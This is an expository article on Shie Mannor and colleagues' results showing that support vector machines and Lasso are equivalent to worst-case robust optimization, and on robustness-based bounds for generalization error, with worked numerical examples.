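# Shie Mannor's work on robustness, regularization and generalization

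## Background: worst cases, penalties and new data

Shie Mannor is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the Technion in Israel who studies machine learning and decision-making under uncertainty. Between 2008 and 2012 he worked with Huan Xu and Constantine Caramanis on robustness, which here means preparing for errors in the data, and regularization, which means discouraging a learning algorithm from choosing large weights. Researchers on classification had mostly treated the two separately. Mannor, Xu and Caramanis showed that two standard learning methods, the support vector machine and Lasso, do both at once. Xu and Mannor then used a related form of robustness to study why a rule learned from old data works on new data. In 2021 Mannor, Esther Derman and Matthieu Geist extended the connection between robustness and regularization to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm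 learns to make a sequence of choices.

### What a learning algorithm minimizes

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers. The maker of a spam filter, for instance, collects emails that people have sorted and wants a rule that will sort new ones. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ lists the features as numbers (such as how often certain keywords occur) and $y$ is the answer. The task is classification if $y$ is a category and regression if it is a quantity. A linear rule gives each feature a weight and predicts from the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the vector of weights.

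A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake, such as the squared difference between prediction and answer. The simplest learning algorithm picks the weights with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

A learned rule should have a low expected loss on new examples. Nobody can compute this loss, because the distribution the examples come from is unknown. The generalization gap is the difference between this expected loss and the average training loss, and a rule generalizes well if the gap is small.

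A rule's training loss tends to underestimate its loss on new data, because the algorithm chose the rule for doing well on the training examples. Xu and Mannor (2010) point out in *Robustness and Generalization* that this bias is worst when there are few examples. With ten features and ten examples, a linear rule can usually match every answer exactly, including any noise in the answers. This is overfitting, where the rule captures accidents of the sample that will not recur.

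Regularization is the standard remedy. It adds a penalty to the training objective, usually on the size of the weights:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the training loss may increase for a given reduction in the size of the weights. Tikhonov regularization penalizes the Euclidean length of $w$, often squared. Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, refer to ample empirical evidence that such penalties reduce error on new data. There is more than one explanation for this effect.

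### Complexity, stability and a third explanation

The most common answer is that a penalty limits the complexity of the rules the algorithm can choose from. If a class of rules is rich enough to fit anything, a good fit to the training data means little. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures richness as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can produce every labelling of three suitably placed points but not of any four, so their VC dimension is three. Rademacher complexity, a finer measure, is how closely, on average, the best rule in the class can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ on the data points.

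When a class has low complexity, training loss and expected loss are close for every rule in the class at once. Rademacher complexity connects this to weight penalties, because halving the permitted length of $w$ halves the Rademacher complexity of a class of linear functions. Halving the length does not change the VC dimension of linear classifiers, since shrinking all the weights and the constant term by the same factor leaves every label unchanged.

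Another answer is based on the algorithm rather than the class. An algorithm is stable if removing one training example barely changes the losses of the rule it learns. Since no single example has much influence, the algorithm cannot have memorized its sample. A squared Euclidean penalty helps because it gives the objective a single, well-defined minimum, which moves only a little when one example is removed. Support vector machines are stable in this sense.

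In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proposed a third explanation, which treats the test examples as disturbed copies of the training examples. If the total disturbance is bounded, the penalty bounds how much the classifier's error can differ between the two sets. This argument does not depend on how rich the class of rules is, or require that all examples be drawn independently from one distribution. It does require a limit on how far the new data lie from the old, and the guarantee weakens as that limit grows and no longer applies if the data exceed it.

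Xu, Caramanis and Mannor also objected to the complexity view on practical grounds. They argued that complexity-based bounds are often too pessimistic and lead designers to put too much weight on the penalty, whereas noise is a physical process that can be investigated in each application. They also claimed to have established robustness as the reason regularized support vector machines generalize well. Elsewhere in the paper they call it an alternative explanation, which is easier to defend, because the complexity and stability arguments apply to the same machines and showing that a penalty protects against disturbances does not refute either of them.

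### How a worst case becomes a penalty

The third explanation borrows its tools from robust optimization. Ordinary optimization takes the data as given. Robust optimization allows the true values to lie anywhere in a chosen uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ around the observed ones, and selects the solution whose worst result over that set is best:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} \; f(w, \delta).$$

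One can picture an opponent who sees $w$ and then picks the most damaging disturbance $\delta$ in the set. Sometimes the opponent is real, as when spammers change their messages to get past a filter. In other cases the opponent is imagined in order to require consistency, as when an image classifier should give the same answer after a slight change to the image. The approach also suits data whose quality differs between training and use.

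Suppose that a disturbance changes the features of an example from $x$ to $x + \delta$. A linear rule's prediction then moves from $w \cdot x$ to $w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta$, so the opponent's whole influence lies in the number $w \cdot \delta$. Let the opponent use any disturbance of length at most $c$, in some norm. The dual norm of $w$, written $\lVert w \rVert_*$, is by definition the largest inner product of $w$ with any vector of length at most one. Every permitted $\delta$ is $c$ times such a vector, and therefore

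$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le c} \; w \cdot \delta = c\,\lVert w \rVert_*.$$

For Euclidean length the dual norm is again the Euclidean length, and the opponent does best by pointing $\delta$ in the same direction as $w$. Take $w = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $c = 0.1$. The worst disturbance is $(0.06, 0.08)$, and it shifts the prediction by $3 \times 0.06 + 4 \times 0.08 = 0.5$. Other ways of limiting the disturbance give other dual norms for the same weights:

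| Limit on the disturbance | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Worst disturbance | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most 0.1 | Euclidean length: 5 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 |
| Each entry at most 0.1 in size | Sum of absolute values: 7 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| Absolute values add up to at most 0.1 | Largest absolute value: 4 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 |

The step from shift to penalty is short. Let the loss be the absolute error $|y - w \cdot x|$. The opponent may use $-\delta$ wherever $\delta$ is allowed, and so can always push the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong. This gives

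$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le c} \; |y - w \cdot (x + \delta)| = |y - w \cdot x| + c\,\lVert w \rVert_*.$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the disturbance, only the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty's coefficient is the maximum size of the disturbance. If each of $n$ examples has its own disturbance of length at most $c$, averaging the equation over the examples does not change the penalty.

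The penalty can change which rule training selects. For the example $x = (-0.8, 1)$ with answer $y = 1.4$, a rule with weights $(3, 4)$ predicts 1.6 and misses by 0.2, while a rule with weights $(0, 1)$ predicts 1 and misses by 0.4. Ordinary training on this example selects the larger weights. Under Euclidean disturbances of length 0.1, the worst-case errors are $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ and $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$, so training against the worst case selects the smaller weights.

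Uncertainty sets need not be balls in some norm. For a general set, the support function replaces $c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$ as the penalty. Its value is the largest inner product of $w$ with any member of the set. Suppose the first feature is twice as noisy as the second, so the permitted disturbances fill an ellipse reaching 0.2 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The penalty is then $\sqrt{(0.2\,w_1)^2 + (0.1\,w_2)^2}$, which penalizes weight on the noisier feature more heavily. Xu and colleagues interpret the common practice of rescaling all features to similar variance as a tacit assumption that noise is larger in some directions than in others.

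The calculation is unusually simple with absolute error. The hinge loss of the support vector machine, by contrast, is zero for every point that the rule classifies correctly with enough margin, so an opponent may use up part of a disturbance there without causing any loss. The result also depends on whether the opponent can disturb every example fully or must divide a fixed total disturbance among them.

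### Earlier links between noise and penalties

The idea that a worst case can act as a penalty was about a decade old when Mannor and his co-authors took it up. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) studied linear regression with unknown but bounded data and minimized the worst-case length of the error vector. According to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, El Ghaoui and Lebret seem to have been the first to discover the close connection between robustness and regularization.

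Their setting limits the disturbance of the whole data matrix at once. Put the examples in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the answers in a vector $y$, and let the opponent add any matrix $\Delta$ whose squared entries sum to at most $\rho^2$ (its Frobenius norm is then at most $\rho$). The vector $\Delta w$ has length at most $\rho\,\lVert w \rVert_2$. The opponent can reach that length and also line $\Delta w$ up against the existing error, so

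$$\max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F \le \rho} \; \lVert y - (X + \Delta) w \rVert_2 = \lVert y - X w \rVert_2 + \rho\,\lVert w \rVert_2.$$

This is a Tikhonov-type Euclidean penalty. El Ghaoui and Lebret also let the answers vary. If the answers share the matrix's error budget, the penalty becomes $\rho\sqrt{\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + 1}$, because they act like one more feature whose weight has size one. This gave users a rigorous way to compute the penalty's strength from the assumed size of the errors. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) later recovered the version with a disturbed matrix as a special case of their own result. They got Lasso's penalty by limiting the disturbance of each feature separately.

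Another line of work studied random perturbations instead of ones chosen by an opponent. Practitioners had found that adding random noise to a neural network's inputs during training can improve its performance on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained this with a Taylor expansion. If the noise is independent across inputs, with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in each, then the squared error averaged over the noise equals the ordinary squared error plus $\eta^2$ times a correction. Part of that correction involves second derivatives of the network and can be negative without limit, which makes the correction unsafe to minimize directly. Bishop showed that this part vanishes, to the order of the approximation, at the minimum of the total error. The remaining part penalizes the squared first derivatives, which measure how steeply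 the output responds to the inputs.

For a linear rule the first derivatives are the weights themselves and the expansion is exact. If $r = y - w \cdot x$ is the error without noise, the average squared error with noise is $r^2 + \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2$. The worst case over disturbances of Euclidean length $c$ is

$$(|r| + c\,\lVert w \rVert_2)^2 = r^2 + 2c\,|r|\,\lVert w \rVert_2 + c^2 \lVert w \rVert_2^2.$$

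The middle term is what the opponent gains by always pushing in the direction that increases the error. Random noise pushes both ways equally often, so this term averages to zero. With $w = (3, 4)$, $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.1$, the worst squared error is 0.49, while random noise with a root-mean-square length of 0.1 raises the average squared error only from 0.04 to 0.165. Bishop's result therefore describes typical performance under small noise and gives no guarantee against a particular disturbance. For a nonlinear network, it holds only approximately.

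### Robust optimization and robust statistics

Statisticians had used "robust" in another sense for decades. Robust statistics, which Peter Huber and Frank Hampel shaped, is the study of how estimates behave when the assumed statistical model is slightly wrong, for example because a few observations are gross outliers. Hampel's influence function measures how an infinitesimal amount of contamination in the distribution affects the estimate. If this function is bounded, a tiny fraction of bad data, however extreme, cannot move the estimate far.

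In robust optimization, every example may be somewhat wrong, but only within the uncertainty set, whereas in the outlier problem most examples are sound and a few may be wrong by any amount. Robust statisticians reduce the influence of extreme points, for instance with Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Robust optimization keeps the loss function unchanged and makes the rule less sensitive to its inputs.

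Xu and colleagues draw a different distinction. They call robust optimization constructive, because it turns a given algorithm into a robust one, and robust statistics analytical, because it measures the robustness of an existing algorithm. The analytical description fits influence functions, which other researchers had already used to show that many kernel classifiers, including support vector machines, are robust in Hampel's sense. But it doesn't fit all of robust statistics, since Huber's loss provides a way to construct new estimators.

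### The authors and the four main papers

Mannor received his doctorate from the Technion in 2002, spent two years at MIT and joined McGill University in Montreal in 2004. According to the Technion's *Mannor, Shie* profile, he has been in its electrical engineering department since 2008 and a courtesy member of its Data and Decisions faculty since 2021. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) lists his affiliations as the Technion and NVIDIA Research.

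Xu completed a doctorate at McGill in 2009 with a thesis on robust decision-making and its use in machine learning, and has been a full professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University since July 2024, according to Xu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). Caramanis has taught at the University of Texas at Austin since 2006 and holds an endowed professorship, according to UT Austin's *Constantine Caramanis* page. Derman and Geist, who wrote the 2021 paper with Mannor, work on reinforcement learning.

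Their four main papers on robustness and regularization appeared over thirteen years:

- 2008, with journal publication in 2009: Xu and colleagues on support vector machines.
- 2008, with journal publication in 2010: Xu and colleagues on Lasso.
- 2010, with journal publication in 2012: Xu and Mannor on robustness and the generalization gap.
- 2021: Derman, Geist and Mannor, *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization*, on Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of sequential choice in reinforcement learning.

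## Support vector machines and Lasso as worst-case problems

In their paper on Lasso, Xu and colleagues let the opponent disturb each feature separately. Feature $j$ is column $j$ of the data matrix $X$, and the opponent may add to it any vector $\delta_j$ of Euclidean length at most $c_j$. This suits features produced by noisy preprocessing steps with errors of known size.

### The Lasso theorem

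Theorem 1 of the paper is an equation that holds for every weight vector $w$:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_j \rVert_2 \le c_j} \; \lVert y - (X + \Delta) w \rVert_2 = \lVert y - Xw \rVert_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$. Minimizing either side therefore gives the same weights. If all the limits equal $c$, the penalty is $c$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in Lasso.

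To prove this, let $r = y - Xw$ be the residual, the vector of errors on the training examples. The disturbance changes it to $r - \sum_j w_j \delta_j$, whose length is at most $\lVert r \rVert_2 + \sum_j c_j |w_j|$ by the triangle inequality. The opponent can reach this bound. Let $u$ be the unit vector in the direction of $r$ (or any unit vector if $r$ is zero), and take $\delta_j = -c_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,u$. Every term $-w_j \delta_j$ then equals $c_j |w_j| u$, which points the same way as the residual, so the lengths add up to the bound.

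Suppose two examples have residual $(3, 4)$, the weights are $(2, -1)$ and $c = 0.1$. The residual has length 5 and the penalty is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$. The worst disturbance adds $(-0.06, -0.08)$ to the first column and $(0.06, 0.08)$ to the second. The residual becomes $(3.18, 4.24)$, which has length 5.3.

The theorem uses the length of the residual, whereas ordinary Lasso minimizes its square, $\lVert r \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$. Xu and colleagues note that the two forms coincide up to a change of the coefficient. The change follows from the chain rule: the derivative of $\lVert r \rVert_2^2$ is $2\lVert r \rVert_2$ times the derivative of $\lVert r \rVert_2$, so the same weights solve both problems if

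$$\lambda = 2c\,\lVert r \rVert_2,$$

with $r$ the residual at the solution. If the weights in the example were the solution, $c = 0.1$ would correspond to $\lambda = 1$. On another dataset, where the solution leaves a residual of length 10, $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to $c = 0.05$. Someone who fixes $\lambda$ in advance thus learns only after training how large a disturbance the solution guards against. The conversion fails if the solution fits the data perfectly, since the residual is then zero.

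Belloni and co-authors proposed the unsquared form in 2011 as the square-root Lasso, because a suitable coefficient for it can be chosen without knowing how noisy the answers are. The usual error bounds for ordinary Lasso require a $\lambda$ that grows with the noise level, which users rarely know. The conversion formula makes this difference plausible, because noisier answers leave a longer residual and a fixed $c$ then corresponds to a larger $\lambda$.

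### Why some weights are exactly zero

The usual explanation for Lasso's zero weights is that a feature is left out if it improves the fit by less than the penalty on its weight. Xu and colleagues instead derived the zeros from the worst-case problem. Their Theorem 5 shows, roughly, that a feature gets zero weight if some permitted disturbance would make it useless.

To see why, suppose the opponent has moved some columns and the best robust weights for the moved data ignore them. These weights do equally well on the original data, because a column with zero weight has no effect on the residual. Any other choice of weights has at least as large a worst case on the original data as on the moved data, because the opponent could have made the same move there. The weights that ignore the moved columns are therefore also optimal for the original problem.

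Theorem 6 describes this geometrically. Given a set of retained features, any other feature's column has a part that lies in the span of the retained columns and the answers $y$. If this part is shorter than $c$, the opponent can remove it. The rest of the column is at right angles to the answers and to every retained feature, so any weight on it only lengthens the residual, and the feature gets zero weight. With answers $(5, 0)$, a single feature $(0.05, 1)$ and $c = 0.1$, the opponent can move the feature to $(0, 1)$, which is at right angles to the answers. Comparing the residual with the penalty gives the same result, since each unit of weight shortens the residual by at most 0.05 and adds 0.1 to the penalty.

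The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Lasso often drops a feature that is strongly correlated with the answers because the retained features already account for the correlation, and Theorem 6 does not cover that case. The argument also does not show that Lasso finds the features that generated the answers, since it assumes nothing about how the data arose. Its advantage is that it also predicts zero coefficients for losses other than least squares, because Theorem 5 holds for any norm of the residual.

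### Other uncertainty sets, other penalties

The opponent can also face a joint limit across features, with some norm of the vector of column disturbance lengths being at most $l$. If that norm ignores the signs and order of the entries, the penalty is $l$ times the dual norm of the weights, by Corollary 1 of the Lasso paper. For example, if the largest column length is at most 0.1, the penalty for the weights $(2, -1)$ is 0.3, as in Lasso. If the lengths add up to at most 0.1, the opponent does the most damage by disturbing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the penalty is 0.2. If the Euclidean norm of the lengths is at most 0.1, the penalty is about 0.22, in line with El Ghaoui and Lebret's result. Xu and colleagues also allowed sets in which at most $k$ features are corrupted, for which the penalty is $c$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights.

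They recommended choosing the limits based on what is known about the noise. If its distribution is known, $c_j$ can be set so that the length of the error in feature $j$ exceeds it with, say, 5% probability. If only the mean and covariance are known, a convex program bounds that probability.

Every such norm has a matching uncertainty set, so the equivalence alone is not evidence that a given penalty suits the noise in an application. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, addressed the related concern that Lasso's penalty is an artifact of the chosen set. They showed that the same set can be defined without absolute values, as exactly the disturbances that change the predictions by at most $c$ times the number of nonzero weights, for all weight vectors of length at most one. This definition ties the set to sparsity,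 but not to any physical source of error. The equivalence now appears in textbooks such as Lu's *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), which presents it alongside Lasso's error bounds.

### The support vector machine and a shared budget

For classification, let the answers be $y_i = \pm 1$ and add a constant term $b$ to the linear rule. The margin of an example is $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$, which is negative if the rule misclassifies it. The hinge loss is one minus the margin, or zero if the margin is at least one. The support vector machine minimizes the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the length of $w$.

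Xu and colleagues let the opponent disturb all the examples but made them share one budget. If no linear rule classifies all the training data correctly, then

$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert \le c} \; \sum_i \max\{0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\} = \sum_i \max\{0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\} + c\,\lVert w \rVert_*$$

for every $w$ and $b$. This is Corollary 4 of their paper on support vector machines. Bertsimas and Fertis observed the equivalence independently in 2008, according to a footnote there.

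A disturbance of length $a$ lowers an example's margin by at most $a \lVert w \rVert_*$, so it raises the hinge loss by at most the same amount. The total increase is therefore at most $c\lVert w \rVert_*$, however the opponent divides the budget $c$. The opponent can reach this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, because its loss is already positive and rises by the full amount that the margin falls. With $w = (3, 4)$, Euclidean disturbances and $c = 0.1$, an example with margin $-0.2$ has a hinge loss of 1.2. Moving it by 0.1 in the worst direction lowers the margin by 0.5 and raises the loss to 1.7. If the opponent used half the budget on an example with margin 2, that example's loss would stay at zero.

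Earlier robust classifiers gave each example a separate budget. If 100 examples may each move by 0.1 and all have positive loss, the total increase is $100 \times 0.5 = 50$ instead of 0.5. Xu and colleagues considered this too conservative because it allows every example to have the worst error at once. The comparison depends on the size of the budgets, however, since separate budgets of 0.001 would add at most 0.5 in total.

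Theorem 3, from which the corollary follows, covers a range of uncertainty sets. At one end, the opponent may disturb only one example of its choice. At the other, it may divide the budget among the examples in any proportions. Every set in this range gives the same penalty, the support function of the set of disturbances permitted for a single example. The penalty therefore depends on how much total damage the noise can do, but not on how the noise is distributed among the examples.

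The theorem also suggests ways to set $c$. If the total disturbance stays under $c$ with 95% probability, then the penalized objective is an upper bound on the loss under the actual noise with at least that probability. If the user instead has a prior distribution for the total disturbance and wants to minimize the expected worst-case loss, $c$ should be the prior mean, because the penalty is linear in $c$. Xu and colleagues also proposed estimating the size and direction of the noise by splitting the training data into halves and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other.

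The standard support vector machine penalizes the squared length of $w$, with a penalty $a\lVert w \rVert_2^2$. As with Lasso, the unsquared penalty $c\lVert w \rVert_2$ gives the same solution for a suitable coefficient, which depends on the data. Here $c = 2a\lVert w \rVert_2$, with $w$ taken at the solution.

### When a line separates the classes

The theorem requires data that no linear rule separates. On separable data, the penalized objective may be only an upper bound on the worst case. Suppose that $w = (3, 4)$ gives every example a margin of at least 2. A total disturbance of 0.1 can lower a margin by at most 0.5, so every margin stays at least 1.5 and the hinge loss stays zero. The worst-case loss is therefore zero, while the penalty is 0.5.

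The two problems can then produce different rules. If some line has every example on its correct side and more than $c$ away, robust training reaches zero loss with that line, and the loss stays at zero however much the weights grow. Longer weight vectors are therefore no worse in robust training, although the penalized problem still penalizes them. The bound is nevertheless exact at the penalized problem's solution, because some example there has a margin of at most one (otherwise shorter weights would do better) and the opponent can use the budget on that example. The formula thus gives the trained machine's worst-case loss, but another rule may have a smaller one.

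Xu and colleagues conceded the point for support vector machines that use the popular Gaussian kernel. A kernel method maps the inputs into a larger feature space and looks for a linear rule there. With the Gaussian kernel, the mapped data are always separable, so the paper claims only the upper bound.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues removed the condition by letting the opponent disturb the distribution of the data instead of the individual points. The opponent may choose any distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the training sample but may not change labels. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. The worst expected hinge loss is then exactly the average training loss plus $\rho\lVert w \rVert_*$, whether or not the data are separable.

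The opponent may now split an example and move only part of its probability. Consider an example with margin 2, where $w = (3, 4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Moving the whole example by 0.1 causes no loss. Moving 1% of its probability by 10 is the same average movement, but it lowers the margin of that part to $-48$ and yields an expected loss of $0.01 \times 49 = 0.49$. As the fraction shrinks and the distance grows, the loss approaches the full penalty of 0.5. The penalty is therefore exact only if the opponent can create tiny probabilities of enormous errors, which requires features that can take any value. For features with natural limits, such as pixel intensities or blood glucose levels, the penalty may again overstate the worst case.

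If the opponent may only move whole examples, by at most $\rho$ on average, the Wasserstein value is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved that the two values are equal under a generalized version of the non-separability condition. Logistic regression never meets this condition, because its loss is steepest only at infinitely negative margins, yet its norm penalty is exact in the Wasserstein setting. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also criticized the ban on changing labels because it assumes that every label is correct. Their own models count a label change as a finite amount of movement, and the result is no longer a plain norm penalty.

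In regression, the cost of moving probability also determines the penalty. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) gives an exact formula for absolute error when this cost varies with direction. The penalty is larger on weights in directions where the cost is lower. The cost has adjustable parameters, so an algorithm can learn both the cost and the penalty from data.

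### A separate budget for every example

Adversarial training, a common defence of neural networks against small malicious changes to their inputs, returns to separate budgets. It evaluates each example at the worst point within a distance $\delta$. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out what this does to linear models. The hinge loss of one example becomes

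$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) + \delta \lVert w \rVert_*\}.$$

The penalty is now inside the loss. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an example needs a margin of 1.5 instead of 1 to avoid any loss, so an example with margin 2 contributes nothing. The formula needs no condition on separability, but it does not describe the standard support vector machine. Ribeiro and colleagues call their classification result a generalization of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor's Theorem 3. Their result covers a wider range of losses, but it does not generalize the theorem's shared budget, because each of their examples has its own.

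For squared error, adversarial training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(|y_i - w \cdot x_i| + \delta \lVert w \rVert_*\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example with residual $(3, 4)$ and weights $(2, -1)$, suppose every entry of the data matrix can change by up to 0.1. Each error can then grow by 0.3, to $(3.3, 4.3)$, which raises the length of the residual from 5 to 5.42, compared with 5.3 under Lasso's column limits. The increase depends on how evenly the errors are spread over the examples. With residual $(5, 0)$ and the same weights, the same disturbance raises the length only to 5.31, so the increase is not a fixed multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$.

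Bertsimas and Copenhaver determined when such a mismatch occurs. Suppose the loss is the $p$-norm of the residual (the sum of absolute errors for $p = 1$, Euclidean length for $p = 2$, the largest absolute error for $p = \infty$), and the $q$-norm of the disturbance matrix, taken over all its entries, is limited. The worst case equals loss plus penalty for all data only if $p = q$ or $p$ is 1 or $\infty$. In the other cases, the norm penalty exceeds the true increase for almost every residual. For Euclidean loss and entries of absolute value at most $\lambda$, the increase lies between $\lambda\lVert w \rVert_1$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda\lVert w \rVert_1$, so with 100 examples the upper bound is ten times the lower. They also constructed cases in which the robust and penalized problems share no solution, whatever the penalty's coefficient.

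In practice the solutions can still be close. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training with entrywise limits and Lasso gave almost the same weights as their parameters varied. They proved that the solutions coincide if the features have mean zero, the answers are positive and the weights are small enough. For classification, *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) reports that a support vector machine trained against uncertain data without an explicit penalty behaved much like a standard one with stronger regularization. That comparison covered test accuracy and the objective value, which can agree even when the learned weights differ.

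When there are more features than examples, Lasso approaches a perfect fit gradually as its penalty shrinks to zero, whereas adversarial training fits the training data perfectly for every $\delta$ below a positive threshold. For example, suppose the answer is 1, the feature vector has length one, and the rule predicts $a$. The worst-case error is $|1 - a| + \delta|a|$, which is smallest at $a = 1$ for any $\delta$ below 1 and at $a = 0$ for any $\delta$ above it, so the solution jumps from a perfect fit to no fit as $\delta$ passes 1. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw similarly abrupt transitions to a perfect fit.

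Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, placed both methods in one family. They used Wasserstein distances of order $p$, which charge for the $p$-th power of the distance moved, and proved that for squared error and $p$ from 2 to infinity the worst case is exactly

$$\max_{t \ge 0,\; \lVert t \rVert_p \le n^{1/p}\delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(|y_i - w \cdot x_i| + t_i \lVert w \rVert_*\right)^2.$$

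Here $t_i$ is the budget that the opponent gives example $i$. At $p = \infty$ every example receives the full $\delta$, which is adversarial training. At $p = 2$, with entrywise limits on each example's disturbance, the formula is the square-root Lasso, and the opponent gives more to the examples with larger errors. For the residual $(3, 4)$ and a total Euclidean budget of 0.1, the shares are 0.06 and 0.08, the same disturbance as in the proof of Theorem 1. Below $p = 2$ the worst case is infinite, because moving a small probability far away increases the squared error faster than it uses up the budget. Stefansson and colleagues showed that a suitable $\delta$ does not depend on the noise level throughout the family, so this advantage of the square-root Lasso remains when the penalty is inside the loss.

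## From robustness to error on new data

The worst-case results for the support vector machine and Lasso concern disturbances of the training data. Xu and colleagues also treated test points as disturbed copies of training points, and used this view to prove that support vector machines are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest error any rule can achieve as the sample grows.

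### Pairing test points with training points

Draw $m$ training points and $m$ test points independently from one distribution with bounded inputs. A training point and a test point can form a pair if they have the same label and lie within distance $c$ of each other, and no point may belong to two pairs. Moving a point by $c$ raises its hinge loss by at most $c\lVert w \rVert_2$, so a paired test point has at most its partner's loss plus $c\lVert w \rVert_2$. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least one, and an unpaired test point adds at most one error. Therefore

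$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{average training hinge loss} + c\,\lVert w \rVert_2 + u,$$

where $u$ is the share of test points without a partner. The first two terms on the right are the penalized training objective. The pairing depends only on the data, so the inequality holds for every $w$ at once, including the one that training selects.

To show that $u$ tends to zero, Xu and colleagues divided the input space into cubes with diagonal $c$, separately for each label. Any two points in the same cube can form a pair. There are finitely many cubes, so in a large sample each cube contains nearly equal numbers of training and test points. For example, a cube with 48 training points and 52 test points leaves only four test points unpaired.

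For consistency, $c$ must also shrink to zero, but slowly enough that $u$ still vanishes, and the kernel must be rich enough to approximate any continuous function. The rest of the argument follows a 2005 proof by Steinwart, except that Xu and colleagues replaced its last step, which had relied on VC dimension and stability. In their Lasso paper, they proved consistency differently, using the fact that the set of distributions Lasso is robust to includes a smoothed version of the training sample, which approaches the true distribution.

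With a kernel, paired points must be close in the feature space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. Xu and colleagues therefore counted cubes in the original input space and required the kernel to map nearby inputs to nearby features. A kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others violates this condition. It places any two different inputs at distance $\sqrt{1 + 1 - 0} = \sqrt{2}$, so for smaller $c$ a test point can be paired only with an identical training point. A learner using this kernel gives the same answer to every new input, so its error on new inputs is 50% if the classes are equally common, although its training error can be arbitrarily small.

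### The bound and its proof

Xu and Mannor based a general definition of robustness on the division into cells. An algorithm is $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if the space of examples can be partitioned into $K$ cells, chosen independently of the training data, such that the learned rule's losses at a training point and at any other point in the same cell differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The value of $\varepsilon$ may depend on the training data. For example, if every training point is more than $\gamma$ away from a classifier's decision boundary, cells of diameter $\gamma$ with one label each give $\varepsilon = 0$ for the loss that counts errors.

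Their Theorem 3 assumes $n$ independent training points and losses between 0 and $M$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|\text{expected loss} - \text{average training loss}| \;\le\; \varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K \ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Let $p_i$ be the probability of cell $i$, $q_i$ the share of training points in it, and $L_i$ the learned rule's expected loss on a new point from that cell. The rule's overall expected loss is $\sum_i p_i L_i$. The proof compares both this and the training loss with $\sum_i q_i L_i$.

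Replacing each training point's loss with the expected loss in its cell turns the training loss into $\sum_i q_i L_i$. By robustness, this changes each term, and therefore the average, by at most $\varepsilon$. The remaining difference, $\sum_i (p_i - q_i) L_i$, is at most $M \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$.

The last sum is twice the largest amount by which the probability of any union of cells exceeds its share of the training points. For a single union, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an excess of at least $t/2$ by $e^{-nt^2/2}$. There are $2^K$ unions, so the sum reaches $t$ with probability at most $2^K e^{-nt^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the theorem.

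With $M = 1$, $K = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.12. It can be halved by replacing $M$ with $M/2$, because the differences $p_i - q_i$ add up to zero. The learned rule matters only in the step that uses $\varepsilon$. The probability argument is about how many points fall in each cell, so it doesn't depend on how rich the class of rules is.

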